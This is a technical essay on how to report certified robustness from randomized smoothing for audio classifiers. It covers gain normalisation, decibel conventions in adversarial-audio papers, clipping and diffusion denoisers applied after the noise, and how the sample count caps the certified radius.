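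Software can change the units without the author noticing. In version 2.8 of torchaudio, a common audio library, the loading function could return either integers or values between −1 and 1, depending on an argument called `normalize`. According to PyTorch's documentation, this argument has nothing to do with volume, and the current version ignores it and always returns the floating-point values. An old script written to load integers now gets numbers 32,768 times smaller.

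If the script used a noise level of 82, which suits integers, the new noise drowns the signal and the author will notice. The reverse mistake is harder to spot. Noise with $\sigma = 0.0025$ on integer samples is a four-hundredth of one step, so it hardly affects the classifier, and certified accuracy looks excellent. The radius of 0.008 is then less than a hundredth of a step and covers no change that a 16-bit file could contain. For a one-second clip at 5% of full scale, the SNR-equivalent radius would be 148 dB, which would alert a reader immediately. (RMS normalisation before the noise would prevent the mistake, because it brings both versions to the same level.)

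Reporting the noise level relative to the signal helps in the same way. Olivier and Raj give their noise levels as 0.1 and 0.2 in one place but list 0.01 and 0.02 in their results. They also report that most utterances were 10 to 14 dB above the noise at the smaller level. If that level was $\sigma = 0.01$, those utterances had RMS levels of 0.03 to 0.05, which is plausible for speech. If it was $\sigma = 0.1$, they had RMS levels of 0.32 to 0.50, and speech that loud would usually exceed full scale at its peaks. The correct values are therefore almost certainly 0.01 and 0.02.

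### Gain computed from the attacked recording

A researcher can set the gain from the clean clip, as Park and colleagues do, but a deployed system receives only the recording that the attacker has already changed. It has to compute the gain from that recording or apply the same gain to every recording. Many systems compute it from the recording. For example, a feature extractor on Hugging Face for ECAPA speaker-recognition models by default shifts and scales every array it receives to zero mean and unit variance.

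The waveform certificate still helps in this case, but the radius has to be converted to the recording's own units. Let $u$ be the clean recording after resampling and cropping, and $v$ the attacked one. RMS normalisation multiplies $u$ by a gain $s = 1/\mathrm{RMS}(u)$, and $v$ by a slightly different gain. Both results have an RMS level of 1 and therefore a norm of $\sqrt{T}$, so they lie on the same sphere. The distance between them depends only on the angle $\theta$ between $u$ and $v$:

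$$\text{distance} = 2\sqrt{T}\,\sin(\theta/2).$$

The smoothed classifier cannot change its answer while this distance is below $R$. A perturbation of length $r$, with $r$ smaller than $\lVert u\rVert_2$, can turn the recording by at most the angle whose sine is $r/\lVert u\rVert_2$. Combining the two conditions, and using $\lVert u\rVert_2 = \sqrt{T}/s$, gives the exact radius in the recording's units:

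$$r = \frac{R}{s}\sqrt{1-\frac{R^2}{4T}}.$$

At every noise level in the Park study, the square root differs from 1 by less than one part in ten million at the median radius, so the radius is effectively $R/s$. This formula assumes that the system sets the gain before it draws the smoothing noise and uses the same gain for every noisy copy. Renormalising each copy after the noise creates a different classifier.

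Normalising to a target peak level does not allow this simple conversion, because the gain then depends on a single sample. An attacker who raises that sample makes the rest of the clip quieter. For a one-second clip whose peak is four times its RMS level, this can enlarge a small perturbation by a factor of about 32 on top of the gain $s$, so the radius in the recording's units falls to roughly $R/(32s)$. RMS normalisation avoids this problem because a small perturbation moves the normalised clip by at most $s$ times the perturbation's norm.

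### A 16-bit example

Take a one-second, 16-bit recording at 16 kHz with an RMS level of 0.05. The gain is $s = 20$. If the normalised clip has the study's median radius of 0.007996, the radius in the recording's units is

$$\frac{0.007996}{20} \approx 0.0004,$$

or about 13.1 steps of the 16-bit scale. Changing $k$ samples by one step each gives a perturbation of length $\sqrt{k}$ steps. The certificate therefore covers one-step changes in at most 171 of the 16,000 samples, since $\sqrt{171}$ is just under 13.1 and $\sqrt{172}$ is just over it. It also covers a change of 13 steps in one sample with the others unchanged.

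Rounding to 16 bits changes the recording by more than this radius. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −½ and +½ step, their $\ell_2$ norm over one second is about 36.5 steps, nearly three times the radius. So at $\sigma = 0.0025$ the certificate would not cover the difference between this recording and a more precise version of the same sound. At $\sigma = 0.02$, the study's largest noise level, the radius is about 105 steps, which is enough to cover it.

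The result depends heavily on how loud the original recording was. Warden removed recordings from Speech Commands if their average absolute sample value was below 0.004, so clips well below an RMS level of 0.05 could remain. The table repeats the calculation for the same clip at three levels.

| RMS level of the recording | Gain $s$ | Radius in recording units | Radius in 16-bit steps | Samples that can change by one step |
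|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.0016 | 52.4 | 2,746 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.0004 | 13.1 | 171 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.00004 | 1.3 | 1 |

All three recordings have the same raw radius after normalisation and the same SNR-equivalent radius of 83.98 dB. If the threat is a fixed amount of interference on a cable, the quiet recording is far less protected than the loud one, and neither radius shows this. An author considering this threat should also report the gains, for example the median and the largest in the test set, or give the radii in recording units.

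### Changes of volume

Park and colleagues list gain among the threats that call for waveform smoothing. Whether their certificate covers a change of gain depends on where the change happens. Suppose that the system has already normalised the clip and some later fault multiplies it by $c$. The perturbation is $(c-1)x$, and it stays inside the ball only if

$$|c-1| < \frac{R}{\lVert x\rVert_2}.$$

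At 83.98 dB the right-hand side is 0.0000632, which allows a gain change of about 0.00055 dB. At the study's largest noise level, the limit on Speech Commands is only about 0.0044 dB. A change of 1 dB, which is small for a microphone setting, moves a one-second clip by 15.4, more than 1,900 times the radius at $\sigma = 0.0025$.

If the volume changes before RMS normalisation, the system removes the change, apart from the effects of rounding and any clipping in the microphone. For example, a recording at half the volume gets twice the gain. The certificate then only has to cover what remains after normalisation. A system with a constant gain does not remove the change, so the certificate has to cover that too. For a microphone whose sensitivity drifts, the author should therefore state whether the system recomputes the gain for every recording.

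A complete gain policy specifies the target level, whether it is a peak or an RMS level, which part of the recording is used to measure the level, and whether the level is measured before or after padding. It also specifies whether the deployed system measures the level again or uses a stored constant. Park and colleagues do not state the target level, so readers have to work it out from the published ratios.

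### Decibels in attack papers

Readers may compare a certified radius in decibels with the size of attacks, but attack papers use decibels for several ratios. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made a speech recogniser transcribe any phrase they chose, with a 100% success rate. They measured the perturbation by its largest sample relative to the largest sample of the original, the same peak measure that Ryou and colleagues later used. The average was −31 dB, and 95% of the values lay between −15 and −45 dB.

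Changing the sign of a peak ratio does not turn it into an SNR. For a one-second clip whose peak is four times its RMS level, any perturbation whose peak is a thousandth of the clip's peak has a peak ratio of −60 dB. Its SNR is 90 dB if it is a single-sample click, but 48 dB if it has the same size in every sample. Olivier and Raj write that Carlini and Wagner report SNRs between 30 and 40 dB, but the original figures are peak ratios.

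*Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), a different paper that hides its attacks with vocal masks, defines decibels as ten times the logarithm of a ratio of sound intensities. The formula as printed compares the whole attacked recording with the original, so it does not measure the size of the perturbation. For example, two unrelated sounds of the same intensity would score 0 dB.

Percentages cause similar confusion because they can refer to power or amplitude. *SirenAttack* (2019) reports an average SNR of 18.72 dB on one collection and describes it as less than 2% distortion. This is correct for power, since the perturbation has about 1.3% of the signal's power, but its amplitude is about 11.6% of the signal's. Certified radii are amplitudes, so a reader who compared this 2% with a certified ratio of, for example, 1% would underestimate the gap by a factor of almost six. An average in decibels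 also hides the spread. Two clips at 10 dB and 30 dB average 20 dB, but relative to its signal, the first perturbation has ten times the amplitude of the second.

Olivier and Raj's attack results use the same formula as the SNR-equivalent radius, so the two can be compared directly. An attack on their undefended speech recogniser succeeded at 27 dB on average, and against their smoothed models it needed 5 to 14 dB. The largest median radius that Park and colleagues certify on Speech Commands is 65.92 dB, so the perturbations that succeeded against the undefended recogniser were about 88 times larger, relative to the signal, than those the certificate covers. The systems and tasks differ, and an attack shows only that some perturbation of that size works, not that smaller ones fail. Even so, the certificates do not show protection against attacks of the published strength.

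None of these ratios measures whether a person would hear the change. *Dompteur: Taming Audio Adversarial Examples*, a 2021 paper on a defence for speech recognition, uses segmental SNR as a stand-in for perceived quality, then checks the result with listening tests. Segmental SNR averages the ratio over short segments, so it reacts to noise in quiet passages. A certified ball includes perturbations spread over the whole clip and perturbations concentrated in a pause. Concentrating the whole radius in a 10-millisecond pause makes the perturbation 20 dB louder there than spreading it evenly over a one-second clip, and the pause has no speech to mask it.

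### Whether a change of volume counts as an error

Researchers in speech denoising and speaker separation face a closely related problem. They score a system by comparing its output $y$ with a clean reference $x$, and have argued for years about whether an output that is correct but too quiet should lose points. The plain SNR, $20\log_{10}(\lVert x\rVert_2/\lVert x-y\rVert_2)$, penalises it heavily. A perfect copy turned down by 1 dB scores only 19 dB, about the same SNR as the attacks in *SirenAttack*.

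Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, show that the plain SNR can also reward a change of volume that improves nothing. Their example mixes speech with unrelated noise of equal power, which gives an SNR of 0 dB. Halving the volume of the mixture raises the SNR to 3 dB, although the speech is exactly as noisy as before. They recommend the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR), which first rescales the reference to fit the output as closely as possible:

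$$\text{SI-SDR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert \alpha x\rVert_2}{\lVert \alpha x - y\rVert_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\langle x,y\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}.$$

Here $\langle x,y\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching samples. The result depends only on the angle between the two signals, so the halved mixture still scores 0 dB and the quieter perfect copy scores infinity. Two noisy signals at the same distance from the clean one have the same SNR, but a diagram in *End-to-End Multi-Task Denoising for the Joint Optimization of Perceptual Speech Metrics* (2019) shows that their scale-invariant scores differ if they lie in different directions.

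*On Loss Functions for Supervised Monaural Time-Domain Speech Enhancement* (2019) argues for ignoring output level because many neural networks do not guarantee it, and speech quality and intelligibility hardly depend on it. But Le Roux and colleagues themselves list ignoring level as a potential drawback of SI-SDR, and propose a scale-dependent version for applications where level matters. The *Music Demixing Challenge 2021* (2021) ranked entries by the plain signal-to-distortion ratio, which counts level errors. *Advances in Speech Separation* (2025) recommends SI-SDR as the main measure of separation accuracy, with the traditional ratio alongside it for comparison with older work.

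The gain policy determines how much a recording's volume can change before the certificate stops covering it. With a fixed gain, a radius of 83.98 dB covers every recording whose plain SNR relative to the clean clip is above 83.98 dB, and even a tiny change in volume reaches that limit. When the system recomputes the RMS gain for each recording, the certificate covers every recording whose SI-SDR is above almost exactly the same figure, at any volume. Ignoring volume usually suits a keyword spotter. It may not suit a pump monitor, because a pump that suddenly runs louder could be failing, and RMS normalisation would remove that sign along with the unwanted changes in volume.

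Both ratios also treat the clean recording as if it were all signal. Jepsen, Christensen and Jensen (2025) show in *A Study of the Scale Invariant Signal to Distortion Ratio* that when the reference contains noise unrelated to the speech, a system that recovers the speech perfectly can score no higher than the reference's own SNR. The effect on a certified radius is much smaller, because background noise only adds to the norm in the numerator. Warden collected Speech Commands through volunteers' phone and laptop microphones instead of in a studio, so the clips can contain background noise. If speech and background have equal power, a certificate at 83.98 dB relative to the recording is at about 81 dB relative to the speech alone. The difference falls to 0.4 dB if the speech is 10 dB stronger than the background.

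## Disclose every transformation applied after the noise

Audio software often changes a noisy copy again before the classifier receives it. It may clip samples that exceed full scale, rescale the copy to a target level, or run a denoiser. Saving the noisy copies as ordinary 16-bit files also clips them at full scale and rounds them. Any step between the noise and the classifier is a post-noise transformation, written $T$. The certificate remains valid, but it applies to $T$ followed by $f$ rather than to $f$ alone.

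### Why the certificate stays valid

The function $F(v) = f(T(v))$ transforms a noisy vector and then classifies the result, so it is itself a classifier. Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for "any deterministic or random function" from vectors to classes, so it applies to $F$. No perturbation of $x$ shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can change the majority vote of $F$ over noisy copies, where $p_A$ is now the probability that $F$ gives a noisy copy of $x$ the winning label.

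The certificate covers an $\ell_2$ ball around the waveform $x$, as it would without $T$. The radius may differ because $F$ and $f$ can classify the same noisy copies differently.

Park and colleagues make this argument in their theory section and conclude, "What changes is the certified function, not the certified set." But in their results section they write that clipping and peak normalisation "change the perturbation set being certified". The theory section is correct. The perturbation enters before the noise and $T$, so $T$ does not affect which perturbations the theorem covers.

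The proof requires $T$ to be a fixed rule that uses only the noisy copy and any random numbers of its own. A rule that also uses the clean clip can break the guarantee. Suppose $T$ rescales every noisy copy to the peak of the clean clip, and $f$ returns "loud" if the peak is above 0.5. If the clean clip has a peak of 0.5001, every noisy copy is labelled "loud", and CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.008 at $\sigma = 0.0025$ with 10,000 copies. Yet lowering the largest sample by 0.0002 brings the peak to 0.4999 (if no other sample is as large), and every copy gets the other label. The guarantee fails because changing the clip also changed $T$, so $F$ was a different function at the two points. An author who renormalises noisy copies should use a constant target, such as an RMS level of 1.

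When clipping comes before the noise, the certified vector is the clipped waveform, and the clipping belongs to the recipe $\rho$ that produces it. Clipping never increases the distance between two waveforms, so the radius also holds for changes to the recording before it was clipped. An author who can choose the order should therefore clip first and leave $T$ empty.

### Four policies and a measure of distortion

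Park and colleagues compared four policies for the noisy copy $\tilde x = x+\varepsilon$. The first leaves it unchanged. RMS renormalisation multiplies it by $\mathrm{RMS}(x)/\mathrm{RMS}(\tilde x)$, and peak renormalisation multiplies it by the ratio of the largest absolute samples, $\lVert x\rVert_\infty/\lVert\tilde x\rVert_\infty$. Clipping limits every sample to the range from −1 to 1. As printed, both renormalisation formulas use the clean clip $x$, which is the problem just described. For RMS renormalisation, the software can use the constant 1 in place of $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, because all the study's clips have an RMS level of 1.

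To measure how far a policy departs from plain additive noise, they define the effective perturbation $\Delta_T = T(x+\varepsilon) - x$ and compare its length with that of the noise:

$$D_{\text{geom}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\big|\,\lVert\Delta_T\rVert_2 - \lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2\,\big|}{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2}\right].$$

The average is taken over clips and noise draws. The table gives it at $\sigma = 0.0025$, along with the norm ratio $\lVert\Delta_T\rVert_2/\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2$, which equals 1 when no transformation follows the noise.

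| Policy | Norm ratio, Speech Commands | Norm ratio, ESC-50 | $D_{\text{geom}}$, Speech Commands | $D_{\text{geom}}$, ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | $6.49\times10^{-8}$ | $3.28\times10^{-8}$ |
| RMS | 0.999985 | 0.999996 | $3.38\times10^{-5}$ | $8.75\times10^{-6}$ |
| Clipping | 271.65 | 230.64 | 264.27 | 238.81 |
| Peak | 351.03 | 350.61 | 346.01 | 346.80 |

The ratios are probably medians, although the paper does not say so. If 271.65 were a mean, $D_{\text{geom}}$ would have to be at least 270.65, but it is 264.27.

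### What the norm ratios measure

A ratio of 272 suggests that clipping makes the noise 272 times larger. Clipping cannot do that. The ratio is large because $\Delta_T$ compares the transformed noisy copy with the untransformed clean clip, which mixes two effects:

$$T(x+\varepsilon) - x = \underbrace{T(x+\varepsilon) - T(x)}_{\text{effect of the noise}} + \underbrace{T(x) - x}_{\text{effect of } T \text{ on the clean clip}}.$$

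With an RMS level of 1 and $\sigma = 0.0025$, the signal's norm is $1/\sigma = 400$ times that of the noise, so even a small change to the signal is large compared with the noise. A transformation that replaced every clip with silence would make a change 400 times as large as the noise.

For clipping, the first term is never longer than the noise. Moving a sample by $e$ moves its clipped value by $e$ if the sample stays within the limits, and by less otherwise. Squaring and adding over all samples gives $\lVert T(x+\varepsilon) - T(x)\rVert_2 \le \lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2$. So the noise accounts for at most 1 of the 271.65, and at least 270.65 comes from clipping the clean recording. Dividing by 400 shows that the part of the signal removed by clipping has about 68% of the signal's norm on Speech Commands, and about 58% on ESC-50.

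The gain policy causes this distortion. A clip with an RMS level of 1 has samples beyond ±1 unless every sample is exactly 1 or −1, so clipping at ±1 damages practically every clip. If the target level had been 0.05, a clip whose peak is eight times its RMS level would peak at 0.4, so clipping would leave it and its noisy copies unchanged and the ratio would be 1. The ratio also falls as the noise grows, even though clipping distorts the recordings just as much. At $\sigma = 0.02$, it would be about 34 on Speech Commands.

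The peak figures don't fit the printed formula. Rescaling a noisy copy to the clean clip's peak changes the gain only slightly, because the noise moves the largest sample by about 0.0025. For a clip whose peak is eight times its RMS level, the formula gives a ratio of about 1.01. Normalising each noisy copy to a peak of 1 would instead give $400\,(1 - 1/p)$ for a clip with peak $p$, which equals 351 when $p$ is about 8.2. That is a plausible peak for short words and noises surrounded by near-silence, so the experiment probably normalised to a peak of 1. The paper links to no code that would confirm this, and the abstract on the ICML website repeats Park and colleagues' range of 230 to 351.

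### Two separate measures

A report can avoid the confusion by giving the two effects separately:

$$\frac{\lVert T(x+\varepsilon) - T(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lVert T(x) - x\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}.$$

The first measures how much of the noise remains after $T$, and the second how much $T$ changes a clean recording. For clipping, the first is roughly the square root of the share of samples within the limits, because clipping removes the noise only from samples outside them. If that share is 80%, the first measure is about 0.89. The next table gives both measures for the Park study, calculated from the published ratios.

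| Policy | Noise that gets through | Change to the clean clip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| RMS | about 1 | 0 |
| Clipping to ±1 | at most 1 | 0.68 (Speech Commands), 0.58 (ESC-50) |
| Peak, if the target is 1 | about 0.12 | 0.88 |

Peak normalisation has the highest ratio in the Park study but may do less harm than clipping. It divides the signal and the noise by the same factor of about 8, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same and no information is lost. In log-mel features, this division subtracts roughly the same constant from every band well above the silence level. A network trained at a fixed level might still handle the quieter clips badly. Park and colleagues report no accuracy for this policy, so its effect is unknown.

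Another weakness of $D_{\text{geom}}$ is that its formula compares only lengths. It can therefore be zero when $T$ changes the perturbation, although they write that it is zero exactly when $T$ leaves the perturbation unchanged. For example, if the clip is one second of silence and $T$ moves all the energy of its input into the first sample, $\Delta_T$ has the same length as the noise and contributes zero to $D_{\text{geom}}$, yet the classifier receives a click of height 0.32 instead of a hiss at 0.0025. $D_{\text{geom}}$ can also be too high. A perfect denoiser would return the clean clip every time, so $\Delta_T$ would be zero and $D_{\text{geom}}$ would be 1, far above the score for RMS renormalisation, even though both of the separate measures would be zero.

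An author can test how $T$ affects the vote by running the same noisy copies through $f$ with and without $T$ and counting how often the label changes. No measure of length can show this. If $T$ changes the label on a share $q$ of the copies, then $p_A$ for $f$ alone is at least $p_A$ for $f\circ T$ minus $q$. For example, if $p_A = 0.99$ for $f\circ T$ and $q = 0.02$, then $p_A$ for $f$ alone is at least 0.97, and its radius is at least $1.88\,\sigma$, compared with $2.33\,\sigma$ for $f\circ T$. With a finite sample, both $p_A$ and $q$ need confidence bounds. An author who wants a certificate for $f$ can also run CERTIFY again without $T$.

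### The fall in accuracy under clipping

Park and colleagues also measured positive-radius certified accuracy with clipping, at $\sigma = 0.0025$. On Speech Commands it was 80.05%, compared with 92.25% without clipping, and on ESC-50 it was 53.70%, compared with 68.70%. Both sets of figures are valid, but for different classifiers. The lower figures apply to a deployed system that clips its noisy copies.

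The fall could have two causes. Clipping may destroy information the network needs, such as the difference between a loud sound and a very loud one. Or the network may never have learned to recognise clipped sounds, though it could have. Park and colleagues mention no clipping during training, so the network was probably first given clipped waveforms during certification.

To decide between these explanations, the researcher could retrain the same network with clipping after the training noise, then certify it with clipping on the same test recordings. The training mismatch is the cause if certified accuracy on Speech Commands returns to about 92%, and the lost information is the cause if it stays near 80%. A quicker test is to run the existing network on clean recordings that have been clipped, with no noise added. The noise is only a four-hundredth of the signal, so accuracy will probably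 still be close to 80%, which would confirm that the noise contributes almost nothing to the drop.

Until someone runs these tests, the figures show a drop of 12 to 15 points only for a network trained on unclipped audio and given heavily clipped audio, not for clipping in general.

### Denoisers

Researchers also put transformations after the noise on purpose. An ordinary classifier labels noisy inputs badly, which keeps $p_A$ and the radius small. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a network to remove Gaussian noise and placed it in front of an existing, unchanged ImageNet classifier. The denoiser raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. They state that the guarantee is for the combined classifier, "not the old pretrained classifier".

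Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. On CIFAR-10, the best denoisers learned to preserve the classifier's label instead of only reproducing the clean pixels. Such a denoiser is fitted to a particular classifier, so a report should name the classifier used in training. They also certified commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. A provider can replace the model behind such a service without notice, and the old certificates do not apply to the new model, so the report should include the test dates.

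In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Without further training the denoiser or the classifier, they certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. Their classifier was also much stronger than the one Salman and colleagues used, so the denoiser does not account for the whole gain.

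This method adds two rescalings that a report has to mention. Diffusion models learn from images of the form $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x$ plus noise of variance $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ depends on the step. Smoothing produces $x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying a noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ makes the two match if

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ this gives $\alpha = 0.8$, so the software multiplies each noisy copy by 0.894, which reduces the noise to 0.447. The radius is still $0.5\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, because the multiplication comes after the noise and is part of $T$. The second rescaling happens before the noise and changes the radius. The diffusion model expects pixel values from −1 to 1, while earlier papers used 0 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halved their own radii to make them comparable. A reader who missed this could misjudge the radii by a factor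 of two.

The number of denoising steps also matters. The usual procedure removes the noise gradually and adds a little fresh noise at each step. Carlini and colleagues found that a single large step gave the classifier more recognisable images, because the gradual procedure tended to add false details. A deterministic procedure, which removes the noise gradually without adding fresh noise, did better still. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1.0$, one network classified 35.8% of images correctly after a single step and 53.8% after the deterministic procedure. These are ordinary accuracies on denoised images. All three procedures can use the same diffusion model, so the model's name alone does not identify $T$.

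The denoiser's own randomness does not by itself invalidate the certificate, since the theorem covers random functions. The denoiser can draw new random numbers for every noisy copy, provided the deployed system does the same. Alternatively, the author can fix the random numbers permanently, which makes $T$ deterministic, and deploy the system with the same numbers. Drawing one set for each input and sharing it among that input's copies is unsafe, because the votes then describe the classifier under that set only, and the next run uses a different set and therefore a different classifier.

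### Denoising in audio

In *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to recordings of spoken digits. Their system, AudioPure, denoises the waveform with the diffusion model DiffWave before computing the spectrogram. They used 100,000 copies per clip to compare it with a classifier trained on noisy audio. The table gives the certified accuracies at $\sigma = 0.5$.

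| Certified radius | Classifier trained on noisy audio | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 13% |

The denoiser slightly lowers accuracy at radius 0 and raises it at larger radii. These certificates are for a version that denoises in a single step. The paper's main experiments use three diffusion steps and a gradual procedure, and test robustness with attacks instead of proofs. The three-step version kept 84% accuracy under the strongest attack of norm up to 0.253, while the single-step version reached 40% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25. The two versions differ in both the post-noise transformation and the amount of noise, which a reader might miss when comparing these figures.

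The paper's appendix also leaves the noise level unclear. It writes the noise as $\sqrt{\sigma}$ times a standard Gaussian, which makes $\sigma$ a variance, and it chooses the diffusion step by setting $(1-\bar\alpha)/\bar\alpha$ equal to $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$ (its $\bar\alpha$ is the $\alpha$ of Carlini and colleagues). The two readings agree at $\sigma = 1.0$, but at $\sigma = 0.5$ the standard deviation could be 0.5 or 0.71, an ambiguity the paper could have avoided by stating the standard deviation explicitly. If the program added noise with standard deviation 0.71 but calculated the radii with 0.5, the published radii are valid but smaller than necessary. If it added noise of 0.5 and used the appendix's rule for the diffusion step, the denoiser was set for more noise than the input contained, which may have reduced accuracy but left the radii valid. The radii would be too large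 only if the program added noise of 0.5 and calculated them with 0.71.

### Errors that the denoiser leaves behind

No denoiser removes the noise perfectly. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, work out what remains. Let $\epsilon$ be the noise scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and $\hat\epsilon$ the diffusion model's estimate of it. Substituting the noisy copy into the formula for single-step denoising gives

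$$T(x+\sigma\epsilon) = x + \sigma\,(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon).$$

The classifier receives the clean image plus $\sigma$ times the estimation error. It was trained on clean images, so its inputs differ from its training data, a problem called covariate shift. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with $\sigma$. *Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that single-step denoising can produce images unlike real ones. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) says that diffusion-based methods perform well at small radii but poorly at larger ones.

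As a remedy, Hedayatnia and colleagues propose training the classifier on the denoiser's mistakes. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and train on the result. They compared this with the same system using either a classifier without further training or one trained further on ordinary denoised images. The table shows the certified accuracies.

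| Images and radius | Untouched classifier | Trained on denoised images | Trained on the hardest denoised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 45.2% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 23.0% | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

The ImageNet figures come from 100 images, so a six-point gap is six images. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 images and show a clearer pattern. Ordinary training on denoised images accounts for most of the CIFAR-10 gain, and choosing harder examples adds four to six points. Carlini and colleagues had found a similar effect with a different CIFAR-10 classifier, whose certified accuracy at 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.8% after training on denoised images.

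These results make it more likely that the clipping figures reflect a lack of training on clipped inputs. In each case, a classifier did worse on transformed inputs than it could have because it had not trained on them. The comparison is imperfect, since clipping at the RMS level may destroy more information than a good denoiser does.

### What to disclose

A report should list the operations between the noise and the base classifier in the order in which the software applies them, or state that there are none. It should include the following details:

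- For clipping, give the limits and the signal's RMS level, so that a reader can tell how often the limits apply. For renormalisation, give the target and confirm that it is a constant.
- Give every rescaling, including the factor $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and any change of range such as 0 to 1 into −1 to 1. State the range in which $\sigma$ and the radius are measured, and state that $\sigma$ is a standard deviation.
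- For a denoiser, name the model and the exact version of its weights, its training data and noise levels, the diffusion step, and the number and type of denoising steps.
- If the transformation is random, say whether it draws new random numbers for each noisy copy or uses a fixed set.
- Say whether the base classifier trained on transformed inputs.
- Give certified accuracy with and without the transformation where both can run, along with the two separate measures of its effect.

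For the ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues, the entry would list multiplication by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, one denoising step with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model, and a BEiT image classifier not trained on denoised images. It would add that they halved the radii to suit pixel values from 0 to 1.

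## Report the sampling budget and summarise the test set

A certified radius also depends on how many noisy copies of the input the certifier sampled. When the base classifier labels those copies consistently, their number can almost entirely determine the radius.

### The radius ceiling

Suppose that all $n$ copies vote for the guessed class. If the true probability of that class were $p$, this would happen with probability $p^n$. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of $p$ at which $p^n = \alpha$, since any smaller $p$ would make a unanimous vote less likely than $\alpha$. The bound is therefore $\alpha^{1/n}$, and the radius is

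$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

CERTIFY cannot return a larger radius for any input, however robust the classifier is. The table gives this ceiling for $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Copies $n$ | Bound after a unanimous vote | Radius ceiling | Ceiling at $\sigma = 0.0025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.0038 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.0062 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.0080 |
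| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.0095 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 0.0109 |

Beyond 10,000 copies, each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds only about half a $\sigma$ to the largest radius that can be certified. Certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 218,000 copies, all classified the same way, which is roughly twice the number that Cohen and colleagues give. Changing the error rate $\alpha$ has less effect. At 10,000 copies, reducing $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the largest certifiable radius from $3.20\sigma$ to $3.11\sigma$.

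Certified accuracy drops to zero at the ceiling because of the sampling budget, not the classifier. Readers can also use the ceiling to find mistakes. A summary table in the main text of Cohen and colleagues lists $\sigma = 0.50$ as the best noise level for a radius of 2.0 on ImageNet, with 19% certified accuracy. With 100,000 copies, the ceiling at that noise level is 1.91, so the entry must be wrong. The appendix lists the 19% under $\sigma = 1.00$, where the standard accuracy is 44% instead of the 57% in the summary table.

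### The medians in the Park study

Park and colleagues used $n = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, which gives a ceiling of $3.1986\sigma$. At their four noise levels the ceiling is 0.007996, 0.015993, 0.031986 and 0.063972, which matches the median radii they publish for both collections. If one copy in the 10,000 had voted differently, the radius would have been $3.11\sigma$, or 0.00778 at the lowest noise level, so the median clip had a unanimous vote at every noise level.

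So we can learn little about either dataset from the shared median of 0.007996. Any classifier that is unanimous on most clips would have the same median at these values of $\sigma$, $n$ and $\alpha$. With 100,000 copies, the same networks could have had medians as high as 0.0095.

The votes are unanimous because the noise is weak, at most a fiftieth of the signal's level. On Speech Commands, an eightfold increase in $\sigma$ multiplied the median radius by eight and lowered positive-radius accuracy only from 92.25% to 92.10%. More noise would probably have given larger radii with little loss of accuracy, but the noise levels tested were too low to show where that stops. On ESC-50, accuracy already fell noticeably, from 68.70% to 65.53%.

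A report should give the ceiling and the share of test inputs that reach it. If the share is large, the author should raise $\sigma$ or $n$ before drawing conclusions from the median. The published audio figures allow only a rough estimate of the share, and Park and colleagues do not state which clips their median covers. If the ESC-50 median at $\sigma = 0.02$ covers every clip, with a radius of zero for clips that are wrong or uncertified, then at least half of all clips, or 76% of the correctly certified ones, were at the ceiling. If it covers only the correctly certified clips, the share could be as low as 33% of all clips.

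### What α covers

The error rate $\alpha$ applies to each input separately. Across the 5,074 test clips of Speech Commands, $\alpha = 0.001$ allows an average of at most about five false certificates per run. The actual number is probably smaller, because the lower bound on $p_A$ can never exceed 0.99931 and so cannot be too high for a clip whose true $p_A$ is above that value. Even when the bound is too high, the smoothed classifier may still be constant within the stated radius.

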